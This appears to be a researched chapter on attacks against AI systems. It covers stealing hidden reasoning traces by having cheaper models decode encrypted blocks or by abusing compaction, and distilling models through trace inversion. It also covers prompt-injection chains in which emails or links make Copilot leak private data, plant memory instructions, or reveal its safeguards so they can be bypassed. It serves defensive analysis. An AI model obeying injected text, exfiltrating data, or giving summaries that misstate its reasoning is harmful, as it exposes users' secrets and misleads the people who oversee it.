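Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found the reliable method Green had looked for to read the blocks. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in July and published the study in August, after notifying the companies. Their attacker was an ordinary customer with no access to the companies' servers or weights.

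Providers train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but their cheaper models often had weaker safeguards, and many could read blocks that the stronger models had produced. An attacker could therefore give a strong model's block to a cheaper model and prompt it to write out the contents, without breaking the encryption or sending the strong model a suspicious request. The cheaper model acted as an oracle that returned whole passages, whereas Vaudenay's padding oracle gave one bit at a time.

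The Gemini models that Panfilov and colleagues tested could all read one another's blocks. The Claude models could too, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier models, but not the reverse. This made OpenAI the hardest of the three to attack, because the weakest available decoder was a fairly capable model with better safeguards.

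The researchers never had an original trace to compare with the recovered text, so they checked its length against the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported and charged for. Panfilov and colleagues' blog post, also titled *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, gives results for 120 programming problems per model. For all three companies, the median ratio of recovered to reported length was 1.00, and 82% to 89% of the traces were within 5% of the reported length.

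There is strong evidence that the attack recovered the substance of the reasoning, although nobody can confirm every word. The recovered text matches the length of the original, which invented text would do only by chance. Most of the credentials and personal details that the researchers later recovered from other people's blocks also appeared in the visible part of the same sessions, which invention could hardly explain. The blog post concludes that the recovered text can be treated as the original, but the paper is rightly more cautious, because a decoder that reworded some sentences could still match the length.

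The recovered traces were about five times as long as the summaries that customers see, and some contradicted their summaries. On one competition problem, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working steadily through the geometry, but in the recovered trace the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before attempting a solution.

### Copying a model's abilities

Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 traces of up to 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720 with Anthropic's cheap Haiku 4.5 model. This excludes the cost of generating the traces, which an attacker could avoid by collecting blocks that other people had published with their session logs. Anthropic would then see no unusual use of its strongest model, because the attacker would never have queried it.

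They did not train a student on the recovered traces, so their case for the harm rests on other experiments. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats such copying as a safety issue. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. This result supports hiding the exact text, but a capable attacker has better options than training on summaries, as the work on synthetic traces below shows.

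Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already copied Claude's reasoning. They started the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the first 1% of a recovered Claude trace and let it continue. Its answers then shared more phrases with Claude's on 29 of 30 problems. Another open model, Inkling, showed no comparable change. The researchers call this suggestive but warn that it cannot establish distillation. Kimi K3 might respond this way for other reasons, such as having trained on similar public text.

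There is more direct evidence that companies try to copy models on a large scale. In US Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic on three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic attributed over 16 million interactions, made through more than 24,000 accounts, to distillation attempts. These figures cover any kind of distillation, including distillation from ordinary answers.

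OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that specifically targeted hidden reasoning, which OpenAI first saw in early July. The operators manipulated interactions with the models to make them reproduce protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Let Researchers Bypass Hidden Reasoning Protections* (2026), OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI. So at least one group had the motive and resources to use such a leak by the time the August study appeared.

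### Credentials in published sessions

Developers often publish records of an AI agent's work so that others can reproduce it. They may remove passwords from the visible text, but they can't remove anything from an encrypted block that they can't read. The servers accepted blocks from any account, so a stranger could download such a record and decode its encrypted blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They decoded 315,320 blocks and used a language model to flag private information. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained any, but because each session had many blocks, 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one real sensitive item. Some sessions came from benchmarks that use invented people, but in those of genuine users the researchers found 62 API keys (codes that give software access to an account),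 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, along with names, email addresses and postal addresses.

One common cause was users asking an agent to remove sensitive data from a session before they shared it. The model reread the conversation and, in its hidden reasoning, listed the values it had to remove. The published record looked clean but still contained that list.

These totals overstate how much the encrypted blocks exposed. Of the 704 sensitive items in genuine users' reasoning, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could read them without an attack. The other 64 (9%) appeared only in the encrypted blocks, perhaps because they came from the model's stored memory of the user or because the user had deleted them from the visible text. Even one could cause serious harm if it was a working key to a company's servers. The researchers expect private logs to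 contain more secrets than public ones, but an attacker would first have to steal those logs.

Panfilov and colleagues also showed that attackers could plant hidden instructions in a block for someone else's model to follow, and could recover harmful information that a model had considered but withheld from its answer.

### The August repair

The companies acknowledged the report, and by August the attack no longer worked. According to the blog post, they largely fixed it by adding session information to each block, so a block is valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it.

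Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain that works much like the labels on cached prompts. Leaving out some random values that they add for security, each block would carry a label

label for block n + 1 = H(user, session, H(block n))

where H is again a hash function. A block from another account or conversation would have the wrong label, and the server would reject it. A stranger could then no longer decode a block from a published session.

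The chain is less effective against customers who want to copy the model. They own the account and have the whole conversation, so they can replay it in order with every label correct. The proposal would make them replay a complete session for each extraction, which takes more work but doesn't rule out the attack.

Strict rules would also break ordinary features that let customers branch a conversation to try two continuations, switch to a cheaper model halfway through, or shorten a long history to save money. Each feature requires the server to accept reasoning in a somewhat different context from the one that produced it.

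Older blocks carry no such labels, so the provider has to retire the old key, which also prevents customers from resuming old conversations. Retiring the key doesn't protect anything an attacker decoded before the repair. The researchers therefore advise users to treat any secret in a published session as compromised, and to strip the reasoning blocks from sessions before sharing them.

### The October bypass

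The leak soon reopened through compaction, an OpenAI feature that reduces a long conversation to a smaller encrypted item that keeps what the model needs to continue. Becker (2026) reports in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that researchers at the security firm Xint found in August that they could use compaction to get around the new protection. OpenAI deployed a fix on October 23 without disclosing how it works, and Xint published the finding three days later.

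The August repair stopped customers from giving one model's reasoning to another. It did not block compaction, which ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning. The model had to read the decrypted reasoning to shorten the conversation, and it also followed the customer's instructions about what to keep. Xint got the model to copy the reasoning into the compacted item. This item was also encrypted, but other models could read it and repeat its contents.

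The evidence is narrower than in the August study. As The Hacker News explains, Xint tested only gpt-5.6-sol, not OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning came from the researchers' own requests, mostly small puzzles, and Xint did not claim that the method could expose another user's reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI had the original text for comparison. Two cheaper models repeated the item identically, so errors in that last step are unlikely, but the earlier compaction step could have reworded the reasoning. It is also unknown whether anyone used the method before the fix.

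These limits make the finding weak evidence of how much reasoning leaked in practice. They matter less to the conclusion that the August repair was incomplete, since one working bypass is enough to show that.

### Closing a path without removing the oracle

The August repair restricted how a block could reach a model that would reveal its contents. But an oracle remained, because some model still had to read the decrypted reasoning while taking instructions from the customer. Xint argues that any step on the server that does both could leak the text. Before the October finding, Panfilov and colleagues had similarly concluded that encrypted reasoning can "never be more than semi-hidden".

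Storing the traces on the provider's servers would go further than the August repair. Customers would hold only a random reference number, so published sessions would contain nothing to decode. But the model would still read its earlier reasoning when the customer continued the conversation, and the customer could try to make it repeat that reasoning. Deleting each trace as soon as the model has answered would prevent this too, but the model would lose its earlier reasoning, which could make it worse at long tasks.

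Even deleting the encrypted blocks would not stop a model from writing similar reasoning somewhere visible. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) had models write their working in an ordinary field of the interface, without using encrypted blocks and with the normal reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting. On 80 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25% with no reasoning, 91% with the visible working and 97.5% with its normal hidden reasoning. The visible text was therefore useful reasoning, though not a copy of a hidden trace. In open models, where the researchers could compare the visible working with the normal reasoning, the wording overlapped substantially.

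OpenAI has since added defences against several of these paths. O’Shei reports that OpenAI's interface now discards later reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and that filters scan the text a model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

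That is a large improvement against the attacks in the test. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, collecting 10,000 traces would take about 18,500 attempts at the old rate and 5 million at the new one. Five million attempts would be expensive and should be much easier to detect, but that is still fewer than the 16 million interactions that Anthropic attributed to three firms. The new rate also can't account for paths the testers didn't think of, such as compaction in August.

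### Useful reasoning without the original

An attacker who wants to copy a model's abilities may not need its real reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) introduces Trace Inversion, a method that generates a plausible trace from the question, the answer and, if available, the summary.

1. The attacker collects questions, traces and answers from an open model that shows its reasoning, and has another model summarise each trace.
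2. The attacker trains an inversion model to write the full trace when given the question, summary and answer.
3. The attacker sends questions to the target model and uses the inversion model to write traces that fit its answers and summaries.
4. The attacker trains a student on these synthetic traces and the target's answers.

The main test targeted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 10,000 queries cost $173. The table shows how well one student, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did after different kinds of training. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. The open models that supplied traces were DeepSeek-R1, which is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, and a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter version of it.

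| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Synthetic traces, with an inversion model trained on the weak model | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Synthetic traces, with an inversion model trained on DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |

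The student improved when trained on the synthetic traces but got worse when trained directly on the answers and summaries. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the rise from 68.4% to 76.0% on MATH500, but the student scored 71.2% before any training, so it gained only 4.8 points. The attacker could also have used DeepSeek-R1's traces without querying OpenAI. Those did equally well on JEEBench, and for a second student, based on Llama, they did better than the synthetic traces on both tests. Neither student improved on a coding benchmark. Trace Inversion therefore looks most useful when the target is much stronger than any open model the attacker can use.

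Zhang and colleagues also targeted DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is public, to measure how much the real traces would add. The Qwen student scored 71.8% on MATH500 with an inversion model trained on the weak model, and 72.2% after training on the real traces. On JEEBench, the scores were 36.3% and 43.7%. This gap of more than seven points suggests that the real traces were better training data, although the paper describes the JEEBench result as a match.

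Secrecy therefore gives a provider some protection against copying, but much less than it would if hidden reasoning were the only useful training material. OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with summaries doesn't measure this protection, because a capable attacker would first turn the summaries into synthetic traces. None of these studies compared exact and synthetic traces from a frontier model, which would be more relevant.

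O’Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for these tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong. The misleading summaries that Panfilov and colleagues found support this objection.

The case for protecting credentials is much stronger. Trace Inversion can't reconstruct a random password that appears in neither the answer nor the summary, so keeping the block secret from strangers fully protects the password. The reasoning doesn't need to be hidden from the customer who owns the password, and a customer who could read it could remove the password before publishing the session.

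## Joining a leak to other weaknesses

A stolen password does harm only if a server still accepts it and the attacker can reach that server. Similarly, many of the leaks described so far give an attacker one useful thing, and the attacker has to find the rest elsewhere. To judge how much harm such a leak can do, an analyst lists what each weakness in the system requires and what it gives the attacker, then checks which weaknesses supply what others require.

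### Attack graphs

The result is an attack graph, a map of the routes from what an attacker starts with to what they want. Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot through an interface that offers logit bias, and has put a database password in the chatbot's hidden instructions. An analyst might list these weaknesses.

| Weakness | What it requires | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| The interface reveals the final layer | A paid account | The relations between logits |
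| Full outputs are cheap to collect | A paid account and the relations between logits | Full outputs |
| Full outputs reveal the prompt | Full outputs | The hidden instructions and the password |
| The database accepts outside connections | The password | Customer records |
| The image decoder has an overflow | A memory address | Control of the server |

Let F be the set of things the attacker has. The analyst adds whatever the attacker can now obtain, and repeats this until nothing new appears:

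new F = F ∪ {yields of every weakness whose requirements are all in F}

An attacker who starts with a paid account reaches the customer records in the fourth round. The attacker can't use the overflow because nothing on the list reveals a memory address. Five weaknesses can be ordered in 120 ways, but the analyst never needs more than five productive rounds because each round uses at least one new weakness.

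This calculation assumes that attackers never lose anything they have gained. In practice, restarting a server changes its memory addresses and an alarm may close an account, so the graph can overstate what an attacker can reach.

Working backwards from the customer records shows that the company could block the route by moving the password out of the instructions or closing the database to outside connections. Either would be easier than stopping every leak of logits. The graph also shows that the most serious new leak would be an error message containing a memory address, like the one in vLLM, because the attacker could then use the overflow, possibly to take over the whole server.

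The table is too strict in one place. An attacker can collect full outputs without knowing the final layer, though each output then takes many more queries. One attack on a machine-learning system often makes another easier or more accurate without being necessary for it, and a graph that records only strict requirements would miss that connection.

### How one attack strengthens another

In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict such connections. They call the combinations collusion because they imagine attackers with different aims who share results. For example, someone looking for an input that fools a model may send it many queries and discard most of the answers. A second attacker could buy those answers and use them to copy the model. A single attacker could also carry out both attacks.

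Attacks can be combined in two ways. In train-test collusion, an attacker plants data before training so that a later attack on the finished model works better. In test-time collusion, both attacks target the finished model, and one supplies knowledge that the other can use. Seven factors connect the attacks.

| Kind of combination | Factors that one attack can change to help another |
|---|---|
| Train-test | How many rare, unusual records the training data contains |
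| | How differently the model behaves on training records and other records, or after training on different datasets |
| | How differently the model behaves on different groups, such as men and women |
| Test-time | How good the attacker's own data is, especially how far it overlaps with the training data |
| | How closely the make-up of the attacker's data matches that of the training data |
| | How closely the attacker's copy of the model behaves like the original |
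| | How closely the copy's internal design matches the original |

The analyst looks for a factor that the first attack changes and the second depends on. If the first attack increases that factor, combining the two should help the attacker when the increase makes the second attack more effective, but not when it makes the second less effective. If the attacks share no factor, the method cannot predict whether combining them will help.

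Duddu and colleagues used this rule to explain combinations in 40 earlier papers, then tested five combinations they had not found in the literature. The table gives one result for each of the five.

| First attack | Second attack | Prediction | Second attack alone | After the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Copying the model | No help | Copy agrees with the target on 66.6% of images | 40.1% |
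| Copying the model | Inferring whether a group made up 45% or 55% of the training data | Help | 70% right | 98% to 99% right |
| Reconstructing training records | Membership inference | Help | 1.5% of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 3.5% |
| Reconstructing training records | Inferring a person's sex from the model's behaviour | Help | AUC of 0.693 | 0.740 |
| Reconstructing training records | Inferring whether a group made up 50% or 90% of the training data | Help | 63% right | 88% right |

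All five results agree with the predictions, but some are much stronger than others. Copying the model helped the attacker most. The copies learned from the target's answers, so they were better reference models than ones the attacker trained independently, even when their internal design differed from the target's.

The gain for membership inference was small. It came from replacing half of the attacker's own data with reconstructed records, and it shrank to 2.1% when the attacker replaced three quarters. On a second dataset, the rate rose only from 2.5% to 2.8%. Duddu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reconstructions act like mislabelled examples, so too many of them spoil the reference models. They also assumed that the attacker who reconstructed the records could see the model's internal calculations, as a participant in federated learning might but an ordinary customer could not.

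The poisoning result is harder to interpret. Poisoning reduced the target's own accuracy from 62% to 34%, and the copy was about as accurate as the damaged target, so the fall in agreement between them is better evidence than the copy's low accuracy. The paper's text gives poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.2%, chosen to avoid much damage, but its results list rates of 5% to 20%, which seem more consistent with such a large drop in accuracy.

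These five tests can't show how well the rule separates useful combinations from useless ones, because the rule makes only one negative prediction in the whole framework, for poisoning followed by copying. It predicts that all 30 pairs of test-time attacks will help the attacker. Duddu and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic based on correlations. The rule seems most useful as a list of combinations to test. An analyst has to add side channels separately because the framework leaves them out.

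A combination is also pointless under threat models where the attacker already has what it would reveal. For example, an attacker with the weights has no need to copy the model, and one with the full training set gains nothing from reconstructing records. Duddu and colleagues therefore advise counting only the factors that the second attacker still lacks.

### Poisoning that makes membership tests stronger

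*Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, describes the best-known combination of this sort. It shows that an attacker who poisons less than 0.1% of a training set can make inference attacks on chosen records 10 to 100 times more effective. The attacker plants copies of the target record with a false label. These make the genuine record unusual, so its presence in the training data has a much larger effect on the model.

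LiRA shows why this works. Suppose reference models give an easy photo an average score of 4 whether or not they were trained on it. Now suppose the attacker plants several mislabelled copies of the photo and also trains the reference models on those copies.

- Models trained without the genuine photo learn only the false label. Their average score for the true label falls to −3, which is a probability of about 5%.
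- Models trained with the genuine photo learn both labels. Their average score is 0, which is a probability of 50%.

If the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1 and the target model scores 0, the likelihood ratio is e^4.5, or about 90. The same test, which gave no evidence about the photo before the poisoning, now gives strong evidence.

Even a tenfold improvement can change how far an attacker can rely on a positive result. Suppose 1 record in 100 is a member and the test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the test catches 5% of members, about 34% of the records it flags are members. If poisoning raises the catch rate to 50%, that share rises to 83%. The attacker might then be able to rely on the test to learn that someone was in a hospital's dataset, when before they could not.

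In an attack graph, this chain requires a copy of the target record, a way to add data before training, and sufficiently detailed answers from the finished model. An attacker who discovers a model after its release can no longer poison it. Deduplication might remove the planted copies, but Debenedetti and colleagues showed that removing them can reveal that the original was present.

Poisoning also weakens the evidence from an ordinary privacy audit, because testing a clean model doesn't show what an attacker could learn by planting data before the next training run. A differential privacy guarantee covers this case if it applies to the data as the operator collected it, because the guarantee holds for every possible dataset, including one full of planted records.

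### The probability of a whole chain

For longer sequences, Duddu and colleagues apply their rule to each neighbouring pair of attacks. This shows whether each step should help the next, but an analyst also needs to know how likely the whole sequence is to succeed. Take a chain of three independent steps that succeed 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. One attempt at the whole chain succeeds with probability

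0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

A 9% chance may sound reassuring, but the attacker may be able to try again. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.09)^n

For 30 attempts this is about 94%.

Partial defences are less effective when the attacker can try repeatedly. A defence that halves the success rate of any one step reduces the chance of success per attempt from 9% to 4.5%, but an attacker who makes 30 attempts still has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting the attacker to three attempts, without that defence, reduces the overall chance to about 25%. To achieve the same reduction while allowing 30 attempts, the operator would have to cut the chain's success rate per attempt by a factor of ten.

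These figures are wrong if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the third step works 20% of the time because one server in five has a certain flaw. An attacker who tries the chain once on each of 30 unrelated servers still has a 94% chance of getting into at least one. But an attacker who wants one particular server has at most a 20% chance, however often they try, because the chain never works on a server without the flaw. The chain can therefore be a serious threat to an industry even if the threat to any single company is modest.

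The steps within one attempt can also depend on each other. If servers with the third flaw are always old ones on which the second step works too, the chance per attempt is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If the two flaws never occur on the same server, it is zero. The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Detection reduces the attacker's chances. If each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker permanently blocked, the chance of ever succeeding is

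p / (p + (1 − p)d)

where p is the chance per attempt. With p at 9% and d at 25%, this is about 28%, even if the operator sets no other limit on attempts.

Progress that survives a failure has the opposite effect. An attacker who must restart the chain after every failure needs about 26 tries at individual steps on average. One who can see which step failed and keep the earlier gains needs only 1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.2, or about 8. Vaudenay's padding attack has the same advantage. An attacker can also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

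### EchoLeak, link by link

Assistants that read private data give attackers many opportunities to chain weaknesses together. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that employee can open and adding relevant passages to a language model's prompt. In January 2025 the security group Aim Labs built an attack on it called EchoLeak. In the threat model that Reddy and Gujral (2025) set out in *EchoLeak*, the attacker is outside the company, has no account there and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee. The attack only requires the employee to use Copilot for ordinary work.

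The chain had four links.

1. **Untrusted text enters.** The email contained instructions meant for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to detect such prompt injection, but it let the email through.
2. **Copilot retrieves private data.** When the employee later asked a question, Copilot put the email and internal material into the same prompt. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive details.
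3. **An output check fails.** The model wrote those details into a web address in its answer. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links, but its filter did not recognise every form of link.
4. **A permitted web request carries the data out.** The address was for an image, which the employee's software loaded automatically. A security policy allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other pages. It passed the request, and the data in the address, to the attacker's server.

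The first three links in the chain were enough if the employee clicked the URL in the answer. The fourth made the attack "zero-click", meaning the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Closing only the fourth would have made the attack less reliable but would not have stopped it.

EchoLeak also shows why an analyst should be careful about assuming independence. Suppose an attacker emails 30 employees, each with a 10% chance of asking a question that retrieves the email, and the classifier has a 50% chance of missing the wording. If the classifier judged each copy independently, the attacker would succeed about 79% of the time. But it would probably treat identical emails alike, which reduces the chance to about 48%. An attacker who varied the wording could recover some of the difference.

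Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it on June 11. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft had no evidence that attackers had used it.

### SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak

Researchers disclosed five more chains against Microsoft's Copilot products in 2026.

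| Chain | Public disclosure | Severity score | What the victim had to do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 | Click a link | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | 8.8 | Click a link | August 2026 |
| ReLeak, through images | December 2026 | None public | Ask Copilot a question | November 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak, through generated files | December 2026 | None public | Ask Copilot a question | November 11, 2026 |
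| ReLeak, through the code interpreter | December 2026 | 8.6 | Ask Copilot a question | September 17, 2026 |

The security firm Varonis found SearchLeak in the business version of Copilot. An account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes three weaknesses, each of which enabled the next. The attack began with a link whose text Copilot treated as a request from the user. One click on the link could expose emails, security codes, calendar entries and files. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) also describes the attack as one-click theft.

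The published scores for SearchLeak differ on whether the attack requires that click. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) gives 6.5 and lists the victim's action as a requirement, while STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) gives 7.5 and lists no action by the victim. Their other ratings for the attack's difficulty and effect are the same. The lower score fits the published descriptions of the attack better, although Microsoft gave the flaw its highest severity label, "critical".

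Varonis also found CoSnitch, in the consumer version of Copilot, by asking Copilot about its own defences. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Copilot explained why it declined each request, and the researchers used the explanations to map its safeguards and find ways around them. Each explanation was a partial leak that exposed no private data but helped the researchers choose what to try next, so their attempts were far from independent. A model can be wrong about its own safeguards, but the researchers could test each explanation.

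The resulting chain started with a link that made Copilot run the attacker's request as soon as the victim clicked it. At first this exposed only what the victim had shared with Copilot. If the victim had connected other services, such as Gmail or Google Drive, the attacker could reach those too. Another flaw let the attacker plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory through a web page that the victim asked it to summarize. TechRadar reports that these instructions remained even after a password change. Varonis notified Microsoft in December 2025, but the repair was not complete until August 2026.

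*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed the other three chains on December 3. They came from the team behind EchoLeak, which had since become Cato AI Labs. Like EchoLeak, all three started with an email that the victim did not need to open, but each used a different route to send data out.

- In the image chain, Microsoft's Bing search service fetched an image and passed on the data in its address.
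- In the file chain, Copilot created a document containing a link with private data in it. Microsoft's servers processed the document in the background and sent the data out. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.
- In the code chain, the researchers broke the isolation of the tool that runs code for Copilot, and the code sent the data out directly. Microsoft's documentation had promised that this tool had no network access.

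The researchers also used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests. A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can automate many attempts with little effort.

Nobody has reported that any of these chains was used in a real attack. STAR Labs records that Microsoft listed SearchLeak as not exploited, Varonis found no evidence of abuse of CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no affected customers when it published ReLeak. This is weak evidence that no attacker used them, because in several of the chains the data left through Microsoft's own services, and the victim might have seen only a broken image.

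### Ordinary web flaws or a deeper problem

Some of the links would be familiar to any web security specialist. EchoLeak used a trusted server to fetch an address chosen by the attacker, a well-known flaw called server-side request forgery. Lutra Security's record classes SearchLeak as command injection, another old category. The code interpreter failed to isolate the programs it ran. On this view, Microsoft made ordinary mistakes in the software around the model, and standard repairs can fix them.

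The other view is that these mistakes mattered only because the model mixes instructions with data. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports Cato's conclusion that Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. More than a year after EchoLeak, Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of the three ReLeak chains. Reddy and Gujral explain that this flaw is harder to repair than older kinds of injection because database software can strictly separate commands from data, while a language model receives both as ordinary text, and no fixed grammar separates a harmless sentence from an instruction.

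The second view explains EchoLeak and ReLeak better. Data leaves by different routes, but all four chains depend on the model following instructions in an email. Each new ability, such as writing files or running code, added another way to exploit the same weakness. Willison (2025), a developer and writer, had already seen the pattern in a dozen other products, so it is not unique to Microsoft.

SearchLeak and the start of CoSnitch fit the first view better. In both, the surrounding software took text from a link and presented it to the model as the user's own request. Even a model that always ignored instructions in emails and web pages would probably have obeyed, because nothing in the prompt distinguished the attacker's words from the user's. Solving prompt injection inside the model would therefore leave this route open. In CoSnitch's memory flaw, by contrast, the model obeyed text on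 a page it was supposed to summarise.

Whichever view is right, an operator can stop a known chain by removing either the way to influence the model or the way to get data out, because a complete chain needs both. The two views differ mainly in what they predict about the next chain. If mixing instructions with data is the common cause, attackers will look for another way to get data out when one is closed, and the history of Copilot since 2025 supports that prediction.

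### What each repair removes

| Measure | Link it removes | What an attacker might still use |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting instructions in incoming text | Entry, for wordings that the detector recognises | Other wordings |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | The model's obedience, if the model respects the marks | Cases in which it doesn't |
| Keeping outside email out of the prompt | Entry by email | Web pages and shared documents |
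| Requiring the user to confirm requests that arrive in links | The start of SearchLeak and CoSnitch | Email and web pages |
| Removing outside links and images from answers | The failed output check | Generated files and code |
| Approving fewer sites for automatic requests | The permitted web request | Links that the user clicks |

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping some kinds of links and images from incoming outside text after EchoLeak. Microsoft also reportedly added an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. That option breaks the attack chain at its first step, but Copilot then can't answer questions about a customer's email.

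Microsoft has not explained how it fixed CoSnitch. TechRadar speculated that Copilot no longer explains its safeguards. Such a change would make new flaws harder to find, but it would not by itself remove the three flaws that Varonis combined.

Judging by the repair dates, Microsoft seems to have closed the ReLeak exits one at a time. A repair to the common entrance on September 17 would have stopped all three chains, but two stayed open until November. Antipov points out that SearchLeak had also used a route like the Bing one. Cato could still report such a route to Microsoft after the SearchLeak repair. Closing an exit is useful and often quick, but the operator has to do it again for each new exit.

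### Separating data, untrusted text and communication

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. In an attack graph, stealing data through an assistant requires all three, so a rule that prevents them from being combined blocks many attack chains at once, including ones nobody has found yet.

Suppose an assistant has three ways for untrusted text to enter, five private data sources and four ways to send data out. If any entry, source and exit can combine, there are 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 possible chains. Closing one exit removes 15 chains, and adding a feature with a new exit restores the total to 60. If the software instead blocks all outside communication whenever the assistant has read untrusted text, none of the 60 chains can be completed.

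For each task, the operator can withhold internal files, outside text or an outside connection from the assistant. An assistant that summarises outside email could be denied access to internal files, and one that searches internal files could be blocked from reading outside text. If an assistant needs both, it could work without any outside connection, or the employee could have to approve the exact content and destination of every message. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a model that has already accepted an attacker's instructions can't be trusted to follow a rule against sending data.

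The drawback is that companies buy these assistants largely to combine such sources. Comparing a supplier's offer with internal budgets and then sending a reply, for example, requires all three abilities in one task. Approval steps preserve this use, but people who see many requests may approve them without reading them.

The separation is also easy to get wrong. The ReLeak file chain sent data out after the conversation had ended, so a rule that covers only the chat window would miss it. CoSnitch could store an attacker's instructions in memory, so a later conversation may contain untrusted text even if the user opens no outside page. The software would have to keep the "untrusted" label on everything the model writes after reading such text, including memories and files.

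Side channels can still leak small amounts of data when a system blocks all messages to outsiders. For example, instructions in an email could make the length of each reply depend on one bit of a secret, and someone watching the encrypted traffic could infer that bit from the length. At one bit per reply, leaking a random 16-character password would take about 105 replies. The attacker would also need access to the victim's network connection, so this method is far less useful than a web request that can carry the whole password at once.

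## Judging the worst realistic outcome

A channel that leaks one bit per reply may be useful to an intelligence agency that can watch a victim's network for months, but most thieves have easier ways to get a password. An analyst therefore has to specify the attacker's access, knowledge, budget and number of attempts before rating an attack chain. The analyst then has to separate the steps that researchers have shown to work from those that are only assumptions.

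### From a possible chain to a judgement

Debenedetti and colleagues recovered private keys from an output filter, using about 340,000 queries per key with no limit on queries. If a real service charged a tenth of a cent per query and allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, one key would cost $340 and take 340 days with one account, or 10 days with 34 accounts. The daily limit protects the keys only if the operator can stop one person from opening many accounts.

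The analyst can then mark the basis for each step.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The operator puts private keys on the filter's list | Assumed |
| The filter confirms each correct token | Shown, for a filter that matches text exactly |
| The attacker can send 340,000 queries per key | Assumed |
| The answers reveal the key | Shown, for about 90% of 1,000 keys |
| A server that the attacker can reach accepts the key | Assumed |

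If all three assumptions hold, the worst realistic outcome is that a stranger logs in to the server. But if the list contains only public code, the attacker recovers only text that anyone can look up. The operator can check which case applies by reading the list, which is much easier than repeating the attack.

A demonstrated attack gives a lower limit on the possible harm under the conditions of the test, and a proof gives an upper limit for every attacker its assumptions cover. These limits can be far apart. If 1 record in 10,000 was in the training data, a positive result from the best published test might raise an attacker's confidence to only about 0.5%, while a guarantee of ε = 8 with δ at zero would allow it to reach 23%. The lower figure is a fair estimate for an attacker who relies on today's published methods, but the upper one is safer for medical records, which will still be sensitive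 when better methods exist.

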